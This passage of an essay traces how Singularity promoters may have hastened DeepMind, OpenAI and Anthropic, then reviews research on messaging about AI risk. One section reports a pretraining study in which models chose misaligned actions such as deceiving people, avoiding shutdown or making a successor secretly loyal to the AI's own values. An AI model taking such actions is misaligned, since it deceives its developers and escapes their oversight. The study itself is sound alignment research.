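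Frightening forecasts can work in much the same way, because saying that a machine could end the world implies that it would be very powerful. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) treats such promises as part of innovation and asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media.

Moore's law, which Intel co-founder Gordon Moore first put forward in the 1960s, is the best-known example of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted. A chip maker that expected its rivals to keep to the predicted schedule had to plan for it too, and its suppliers had to have the right equipment ready in time. According to MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations*, the prediction and the pace the industry set itself "have seamlessly blended into one". But the magazine called this a "magnificent exception" and thought innovators were generally bad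 at managing expectations. Belief in the forecast helped chip makers coordinate their work, but it could not have produced advances that physics ruled out.

### From the Summits to DeepMind

The Singularity Summits were partly a bid for credibility, but they also brought rich donors together with people who wanted to build AI. In early 2011, Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff, who estimated the Institute's income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000. Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of that, between a third and a half. The Summit made a small profit. The staff listed "evangelism" among their main activities, meaning getting more people interested in their work.

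Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had won a $10,000 Singularity Institute prize, met the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, according to the wiki article *Shane Legg*. They were soon looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do anything a human brain can. Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says that Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk Hassabis gave in San Francisco in August 2010, the month of that year's Summit.

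A New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews supports the main point. In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor when he and his firm put in about $2.25 million.

It is harder to say how much the introduction mattered. Hassabis told the reporters that he had prepared for his meeting with Thiel for a year and planned to win him over by talking about chess, so he might have found another way to reach him. But few other investors would have been interested. According to Shortform's (2026) summary of an interview with Mallaby, Luke Nosek of Thiel's Founders Fund championed the investment when most people saw AI as a dead end. The Singularity Institute (2011) thanked Nosek, among other donors, in an appeal for funds, but the appeal came a year after the investment,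 so his gift does not show that the Institute had influenced his decision.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was another of the Institute's prominent supporters. Its staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to its ideas and had found none. He also invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

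The Institute knew that it might speed up AI by accident. Its staff were wary of seeking patents or selling products, because spreading general knowledge about how to build AGI could "work directly against our mission". Yet in the same conversation, they said that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of their community and might soon hire another, and they offered this as a sign of outside approval. They apparently saw no similar danger in friends of the community joining that team.

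A warning could also bring in money directly. About two years after meeting Thiel, Hassabis told Elon Musk that his plan to save humanity by settling Mars would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history suggests that Musk's boasts about the investment may have prompted Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to buy the company. Google paid $650 million for it in 2014.

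### From *Superintelligence* to OpenAI

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the Institute's central worry to a much larger audience. It argued that a superintelligent machine with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and resist interference, so people needed to learn how to control such a machine before building one. Bostrom had known Yudkowsky for years and drew on his work.

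Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), and repeated its warning that a machine could wipe people out without hating them. In the second part, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* says that Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom at least once that year.

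In an email of 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". He suggested that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Yudkowsky had used the same "someone will" argument to support planting friendly ideas about the Singularity.

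Musk has given a more personal explanation. Metz and colleagues describe an argument at his birthday party in July 2015, when Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, Musk traced the company's whole story to this insult (Fortune, 2026). The quarrel may explain why he was so eager to take part, but Altman had proposed the laboratory about two months before the party.

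The founders of OpenAI took the danger seriously, at least in private. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. In public, he and Musk put more weight on sharing AI widely. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an early critique, quotes an interview in which Altman says he expects OpenAI's technology to surpass human intelligence, "but it will just be open source".

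Bostrom persuaded Altman and Musk that AI was enormously powerful and might kill everyone, but they did not adopt his remedy. In a critical essay on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) reads him as wanting heavy regulation, and perhaps wanting to restrict advanced AI to a small group of government-approved researchers. Altman and Musk instead concluded that they should start another laboratory and give away its results.

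Altman wrote on 3 February 2023 that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", in a post reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023). Yudkowsky had publicly criticised Altman two months earlier. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many of "us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

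Altman is a good source on why he and his colleagues started OpenAI, but he knows about DeepMind's funding only second-hand, and nobody has the evidence to rank Yudkowsky's influence above everyone else's. Yudkowsky has written that the launch of OpenAI "trashed humanity's chances of survival", so Altman may also have enjoyed giving him credit he did not want.

Anthropic came out of a dispute within OpenAI. Amodei, who had ties to the effective altruist community (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers), disliked the commercial direction OpenAI took after a $1 billion deal with Microsoft. In 2021, he and about 15 others founded Anthropic to build AI under much tighter controls. Two years later, the company accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

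Even a cautious company adds to the competition. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Until then, AI companies seem to have been fairly careful about releasing new models.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Institute to DeepMind | Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, who invested | DeepMind would have started later, or not at all, without him |
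| DeepMind to Google | Musk invested after Hassabis's warning; Google later bought the company | Musk's boasts led Google to buy it |
| *Superintelligence* to OpenAI | Altman praised the book, then proposed a laboratory | He would not have proposed one without the book |
| Yudkowsky to OpenAI | Altman called him critical to the decision | How he influenced it, and whether the founders would have gone ahead anyway |
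| OpenAI to Anthropic | Amodei and colleagues left over OpenAI's direction | Anthropic's existence made other companies move faster |
| The whole chain | The people knew and influenced one another | Powerful AI arrived sooner as a result |

### Would AI have come anyway?

The Singularity's promoters made no obvious contribution to the most important technical advance of these years. In autumn 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. They held an auction instead, and the bidders included Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, which dropped out early because it could not afford the price. The three researchers stopped the auction at $44 million, with bids still rising, because they wanted to work for Google. The companies were bidding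 for a method that worked, and faster chips would have improved it in any case.

Hinton needed no convincing that AI was important, and warnings did not stop him. In an exchange from Mallaby's book, Bostrom asked him why he did the research if he thought governments would use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

This makes it very likely that powerful AI would have arrived eventually, but it does not settle when, or who would have built it. OpenAI bet heavily on training larger models with more computing power. DeepMind underestimated this approach around 2019 and fell behind for a while. If nobody had founded OpenAI, Google might have taken a few more years to reach the same point. Part of that delay would probably have been made up later, because computing would have kept getting cheaper and whoever eventually tried the approach could have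 moved faster.

Some founders also had the ambition before they met the promoters. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", though he shared its assumption that a single careful project offered the best chance of safe AI. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his views on when AGI would arrive in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He was committed to the goal years before DeepMind, but partly because of one of the Singularity's promoters. Kurzweil would have written his book without the Institute's encouragement, so Legg's account adds more to Kurzweil's responsibility than to Yudkowsky's.

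The promoters' best defence is that they also created much of the field of AI safety. Legg, who helped found DeepMind, also led safety work there, and many researchers who now study how to control AI first met the problem in the writings of Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Without those writings, the same companies might have built similar systems with fewer people looking for the dangers. Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears also think OpenAI and DeepMind are better leaders of the field than a financial firm or an ordinary technology company would have been.

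The two effects are hard to separate because the same people, and sometimes the same research, contributed to both. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They presented it partly as a way to make AI do what people want. Five years later, a version of the method made ChatGPT pleasant enough to become a mass product and set off a commercial race.

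Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Yudkowsky's introduction would matter much less if DeepMind's records from 2009 and 2010 contained serious offers from investors with no link to the Institute, and more if every other investor had refused. Letters and job applications from before the founders read Bostrom or Yudkowsky could show what they already planned to do. The emails released in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman are useful because people wrote them before anyone knew how events would turn out.

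Historians could also compare laboratories. If those with little exposure to the idea of the Singularity, such as Baidu's, aimed at general intelligence as early as the others and spent as much on it, the idea probably had little effect on the pace. A survey could ask safety and capabilities researchers what drew them to the field and what work they would otherwise have done. People's memories of their motives are unreliable, but even a rough count would be better evidence than a few famous examples.

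### Nanotechnology, where publicity came first

Promotion can also slow a technology down. Eric Drexler introduced the public to molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described tiny "assemblers" that would build almost anything atom by atom, and warned that self-replicating machines might run out of control.

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked at Drexler's field for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted lessons for the young field of AI risk. He found that Drexler's field had attracted little money or scientific attention despite decades of advocacy. Its supporters had sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of chemists, the scientists closest to their subject. The chemists resented the attention given to something with no compelling science behind it. Some also wrongly suspected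 that the publicity had brought in a lot of funding.

In *The Visioneers* (2012), the historian W. Patrick McCray describes how Drexler's campaign helped create public and political enthusiasm for nanotechnology. In 2000, President Clinton proposed spending nearly $500 million on a National Nanotechnology Initiative. But most of the money went to chemistry and materials science, and by 2003, when Congress put the programme into law, its leaders had pushed Drexler's ideas aside. That December, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in a published exchange with Drexler that assemblers could not work, and accused him of having scared children.

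Muehlhauser found a similar pattern in cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. According to one cryonicist, scientists who studied how cold affects living tissue changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Only about 250 people had been preserved since the 1960s.

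Muehlhauser stressed that he was very uncertain whether publicity had held back either field. Both may have grown slowly simply because their main claims were doubtful. But if his explanation is right, early promotion of nanotechnology was partly self-defeating and may have delayed the technology Yudkowsky feared most.

The Singularity Institute had some of the same habits. It sought a public audience before publishing much technical work, and it often dismissed mainstream AI researchers. AI grew anyway, because neural networks began to work and companies could sell them. This supports the view that technical results matter more than promotion. It also suggests that promoters have little control over where enthusiasm goes. Nanotechnology funding went mostly to chemists who rejected Drexler's plans, and AI funding went mostly to neural networks that Yudkowsky thought nobody would know how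 to make safe.

Another of Muehlhauser's cases helps explain why investors took up only part of the warning about AI. He thought the biggest reason neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, succeeded might be that its policies benefited large companies and rich people, who could afford to promote it. People with money to invest in AI benefit from the claim that it will be extremely powerful, but not from the claim that everyone should therefore slow down, whose advocates have had to rely on donors.

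Small sums can have large effects at the right time. Muehlhauser estimated that $10 million to $20 million from early funders played a major part in transforming medical ethics in the late 1960s and 1970s, after doctors had neglected the subject. Thiel's $2.25 million may have had a similar effect on AGI, which was just as neglected in 2010.

### Talk of a race

Altman's case for OpenAI depended on the belief that others would not stop. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, examined such talk of a race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished its risks from those of running a race and of somebody winning it. Talk of a race can make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners on safety, even if no race has begun. They suggested presenting AI instead as a shared effort for everyone's benefit.

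A race can begin because one side wrongly believes it is behind. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States expanded its own programme. Later intelligence showed that the Americans had been well ahead.

A simple game shows when this kind of talk matters. Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to go slowly or race. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the laboratory making the choice.

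| This laboratory's choice | The other goes slowly | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both laboratories would be happiest if both went slowly. But if a laboratory assigns probability *p* to the other going slowly, it expects 4*p* from going slowly and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Going slowly is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A few speeches about ruthless competitors could lower a laboratory's confidence in its rival from 70% to 60%, which would be enough to make it race, and the prediction of a race would then have helped cause one.

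This works only if both laboratories prefer going slowly together. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each would race whatever it expected the other to do. In that case, better rhetoric could not prevent the race, and only an enforceable agreement or a law would help.

The history of the AI companies shows signs of both situations. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into one careful project. In August 2015, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, and by Mallaby's account they used what they heard there to help set up a rival. A few months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, and thinks competition with China is mostly an excuse for a race that Altman and Musk started for other reasons.

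### Companies that warn and build

By 2026, people running AI companies were using the promoters' word. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Hassabis saying that humanity is "standing in the foothills of the singularity". In a June interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he also worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for regulation that could keep up with them.

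In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

Critics judge the companies by what they do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described weakening commitments that July, including growing military use of systems whose makers had once broadly prohibited it. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

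The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, organised another statement in November 2026. The new statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signatories reported by The Next Web included Steven Pinker, who spoke at the 2012 Singularity Summit, and people who want faster AI development.

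Several of Anthropic's leaders had signed the Center's earlier statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) names Amodei, his sister Daniela, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, and notes that Amodei warned Congress that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. Anthropic's usual defence is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. This is reasonable if Anthropic's presence does more to make its rivals safer than to speed them up, but the company has billions of dollars at stake and cannot easily prove that it does.

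Amodei made his own proposals that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted the law to require outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Such a law fits the version of the game in which each laboratory races no matter what it expects the others to do, because it would bind them all at once. It would not resolve the charge that Anthropic helped create the race it now wants the government to slow.

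### When the audience is a machine

Written beliefs about AI may also come true because language models learn from them, which nobody in 2000 planned for. Companies first train these models to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. The text includes science fiction, news stories and essays that predict how AI will deceive people and seize power. A model that learns from them what an AI typically does might then behave that way itself.

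Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this in what they describe as the first controlled study of the question. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on about 550 billion tokens of text each. A token is a word or part of a word. The models differed mainly in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
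- The filtered model read the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents.
- A third model read ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave, making up about 1% of the total.
- A fourth read ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether what the models had learned carried over to new situations.

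| Model | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model made better choices than the unfiltered one, so ordinary writing about AI made the models choose worse. Adding thousands of stories about misbehaviour for each question had a small effect on those questions and none on new ones. Adding stories about good behaviour had a very large effect on both.

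Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further to follow instructions and behave safely, as companies do before releasing a product. The differences shrank but did not disappear. When the models were also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one that had read about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model that had read about well-behaved AI also scored about four percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability. Adding the good examples only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra stories about misbehaviour ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

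The experiment had models choose between two written answers, which is very different from acting in the world. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may partly reflect poor understanding. The models were also far smaller than the leading systems, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance. The filter removed both serious warnings and films and novels, so the experiment did not separate their effects.

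The results still give little reason to stop publishing warnings. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples described an AI considering a harmful act and deciding against it. People have already begun to write text for AI models to learn from, and a group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI for some of the experiments.

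## What experiments and surveys show about benefit and risk messages

The promoters of 2000 had far less control over what people read about the Singularity than Tice and colleagues had over what their models read about AI. The promoters could only hope that a friendly account would reach the public before a hostile one, and that people would remember it. Political scientists and psychologists have tested assumptions like these for decades, mostly on other subjects, and since 2024 a few researchers have run experiments on messages about AI.

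### Framing effects in general

In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this description, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by how many people would die, only 22% did.

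A promoter who talks about curing diseases instead of human extinction is framing in a looser sense, because the two messages contain different information. Most research on political framing uses this looser kind. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. By the usual convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 69th percentile. But effects on behaviour were negligible, and effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people heard competing frames.

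The effects can also fade quickly. In 2006, the Texas governor's campaign let Alan Gerber and three other political scientists randomly choose when its television advertising would start in each area and how much would run. They interviewed about 1,000 voters a day and found that the adverts had strong but short-lived effects on which candidate voters preferred.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how the order of messages affects opinion in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). When opposing messages arrived days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it. For the general public, this is nearly the reverse of the Plan's premise that the first message has the most influence. The finding about careful thinkers is more encouraging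 for Yudkowsky's early stages, since programmers and science-fiction readers who followed a link to a long web page had probably thought about what they read.

People with settled loyalties are harder to persuade. *Framing Effects*, a research summary, describes an experiment that Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Arguments on either side made voters more attached to their own party's position. The Singularity was not a partisan issue in 2000, which gave its promoters an advantage they would lose if AI became one.

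### Headlines and articles about AI

The largest of the AI experiments tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments between February and June 2024. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or all about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not style.

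The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so they also adjusted their results for the number of tests. The table compares people who saw the existential headlines with people who saw none.

| What people rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | Not asked | +0.25, clear |
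| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | Not asked | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no effect |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no effect |

The clearest effect, 0.28 points, is 7% of the scale's range. When participants in the third study also rated existential harm on a scale of 1 to 10, the rise was only 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after the adjustment. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in the second study, and it did not appear in the larger third study. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential disaster.

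Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that a few headlines don't cause a large distraction effect. But they measured opinions, not what people did with their time or money, and critics who worry about distraction are often thinking of journalists, funders and legislators. Their article also gives regression estimates only for the existential headlines, so it provides little evidence about how well good news about AI persuades.

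*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports a study of attitudes to factory robots that work beside people. Participants read a favourable or unfavourable newspaper article and judged the favourable ones more positively, especially in how the articles made them feel. This confirms that they noticed the slant, but it is weaker evidence of persuasion, because a reader can enjoy a favourable article without changing their mind about robots.

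Longer texts may have stronger effects than headlines. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. The readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively, and became less confident that testing could make AI safe. The results were about 147,000 times more probable if the first view had changed than if it had not, and 37 times more probable for the second. The excerpts had little or no effect on whether readers expected AI to replace human workers, and the results were inconclusive on whether they changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI.

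This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The researchers also asked different questions about safety testing the second time, in a fixed order, so part of that change may come from the questions. They could have compared these readers with the other 718 participants, whom they had randomly assigned to read neutral articles about AI.

Those 718 people took part in the main experiment, which compared two versions of the same articles. One version described AI in human terms, for example by saying that nobody understands how models "think", and the other avoided this. The difference had little or no effect on most opinions. Much of Yudkowsky's advice in 2000 was about tone, including humour, emotion and how to surprise an opponent. Hou and colleagues tested only one feature of style, but their results suggest that an article's claims matter more than its wording.

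Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard book talk that March. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if nobody interfered with AI companies rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

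| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this rise as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could also mean that people overestimate how much they know about a subject after hearing it debated for an hour.

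The audience was far from typical. Its average estimate was already above 50% before the talk, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and an average of 16%. Only about half of the 180 people present completed both surveys, and they were not surveyed again a month later. Both surveys took place at the event, where respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors.

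### Extinction, jobs and the race with China

A message can change people's opinions without leading them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 American adults each saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

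Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. In an earlier poll, in July 2023, 70% of American voters had agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. People can agree with a statement in a poll and still not care enough to act. In a 2025 survey of five countries by the Seismic Foundation, one of the groups behind the message test, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

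Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by the theory that reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world. That theory is in doubt because a replication by 21 laboratories, published in 2022, failed to reproduce one of its basic findings. A simpler explanation is that people can picture losing a job. The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone later signed a petition. The researchers are campaigners who favour talking about everyday harms, but they also want to reduce existential risk, so they had no obvious reason to want the message about it to fail.

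Their conclusion raises the same problem of honesty as Yudkowsky's advice to mention poverty before immortality. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction can talk sincerely about jobs, but supporters who join to protect jobs may want different laws, such as a tax on automation, which would do little to control a superintelligence.

None of these experiments tested the message that a country must win a race to build AI, or Kurzweil's message that AI will arrive whatever people do. Politicians constantly use the race message. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American policymakers cite competition with China as a reason to regulate lightly, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz arguing that the United States should win by innovating and not burden developers with "European-style regulations". Their use of the message shows that they expect it to work, but not how many voters it persuades.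 Researchers could test both messages by giving everyone the same account of AI's dangers and telling only some of them that a rival will build it anyway. If that group then supported regulation less than the others, the claim of inevitability would be weakening the warning.

### What polls can say about causes

American opinion of AI has been negative and fairly steady for three years. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. A year earlier the figures were 50% and 10%, so the change could be sampling error.

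The large change came earlier, when the concerned share in Pew's surveys rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. In those eight months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, newspapers covered its mistakes, and prominent researchers called first for a pause in AI development and then for action against the risk of extinction. A national poll cannot separate the effects of these events because they happened at once. If the warnings raised concern, they did not keep raising it over the next three years, although the people giving them became more numerous and better known.

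Internet searches give a rough idea of what caught people's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that year. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. This suggests that a specific incident led more people to look up regulation than years of warnings had. But searches show curiosity rather than support, and campaigners and lawyers helped publicise the case.

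Using AI may also change opinion. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), Americans with less exposure to AI were more likely to support slowing it down. This could be because familiarity reassures people, or because people who distrust AI avoid it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down answers to two surveys from that year by how much people use AI, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because people choose how much to use it. A better test would give a random half of a group of non-users free access to a chatbot and ask both halves for their views several months later.

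The hopes and fears people report are also more ordinary than those the Singularitarians discussed. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Almost half put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, and 64% of respondents held it. The next most common, at 56%, was that people will depend on AI to think for them. Yudkowsky was probably right that the public would respond better to promises of medical progress than to promises of godlike minds. However, companies can make the same medical promises about a chatbot, so a person who hopes AI will cure cancer does not necessarily support building a superintelligence.

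### AI researchers as an audience

Most of this research concerns the general public, but a few thousand researchers have more influence over how people build AI. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considered how to reach them in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), written when few of them worked on safety. He distinguished extrinsic measures, which use rules or incentives to make researchers build safer AI whether or not they want to, from intrinsic measures, which make them want to. He thought other writers had concentrated on rules and neglected motivation, even though motivation can determine whether the rules succeed.

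Baum suggested that advocates encourage social norms in favour of beneficial AI, have respected people deliver the message, frame it attractively, and stigmatise AI that is not beneficial. These methods can conflict. Researchers who hear that their life's work could kill everyone may feel accused and defend the field instead of considering the argument. Rules may then also do less good, because inspectors depend on researchers to tell them what a system can do. The chemists who resented the publicity for Drexler's nanotechnology reacted in much the same way.

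Baum's analysis drew on social psychology, not on an experiment with AI researchers, and the later experiments on AI messages did not recruit AI researchers as a group either. In Kestin and Soares's survey, self-described experts were the only group that became less worried on balance, but only two of the ten changed their answers. These experts had rated their knowledge of the arguments about risk, so they were not necessarily AI researchers.

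The history since 2017 suggests that warnings did not turn the whole profession against safety. The 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, found a median risk of 5%, a high estimate for people to give of the chance that their own field will cause a catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio then became the respected messengers that Baum had recommended, and many employees of AI companies signed the 2026 statement on pacing AI development, though signing a statement is easier than leaving a job or refusing to train a model. Much of this change may have come from the technology itself, because researchers who watched their own models improve every few months did not need an advocate to tell them that AI was becoming powerful.

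### The premises of 2000

The Plan assumed that a short account of an unfamiliar idea can change what people believe about it, and the experiments support this. Newcomers changed their views most at the Harvard event, which fits Yudkowsky's wish to reach people before they had made up their minds.

The evidence gives much less support to the claim that hearing a friendly version early protects an audience against later hostile ones. Opinions fade, most people give extra weight to what they heard last, and competing messages partly cancel each other out. To keep the public's support, promoters would have had to repeat their message for years, which a group with a few hundred supporters did not have the resources to do.

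Modern experiments call for caution partly because their participants have already heard a great deal about AI. Druckman and Thomas Leeper pointed out in 2012 that an experiment can show a small effect because its participants had already met the same message outside the laboratory. Almost nobody in 2000 had an opinion about the Singularity, so a first article might have had a larger effect then than five headlines had in 2024, though not necessarily a longer-lasting one.

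Surveys cannot test the premise that more support makes a good outcome more likely, because the outcome depends on what people support and whether the resulting AI is safe. Experiments are also badly suited to measuring recruitment. Yudkowsky expected about one active helper per 1,000 readers. At that rate, there is only about a 9% chance that the 97 people who read Hou and colleagues' alarming articles included at least one. If Hoes and Gilardi divided their participants equally, about 2,700 saw the existential headlines, and perhaps three of them would become active helpers, which would hardly change an average on a five-point scale.

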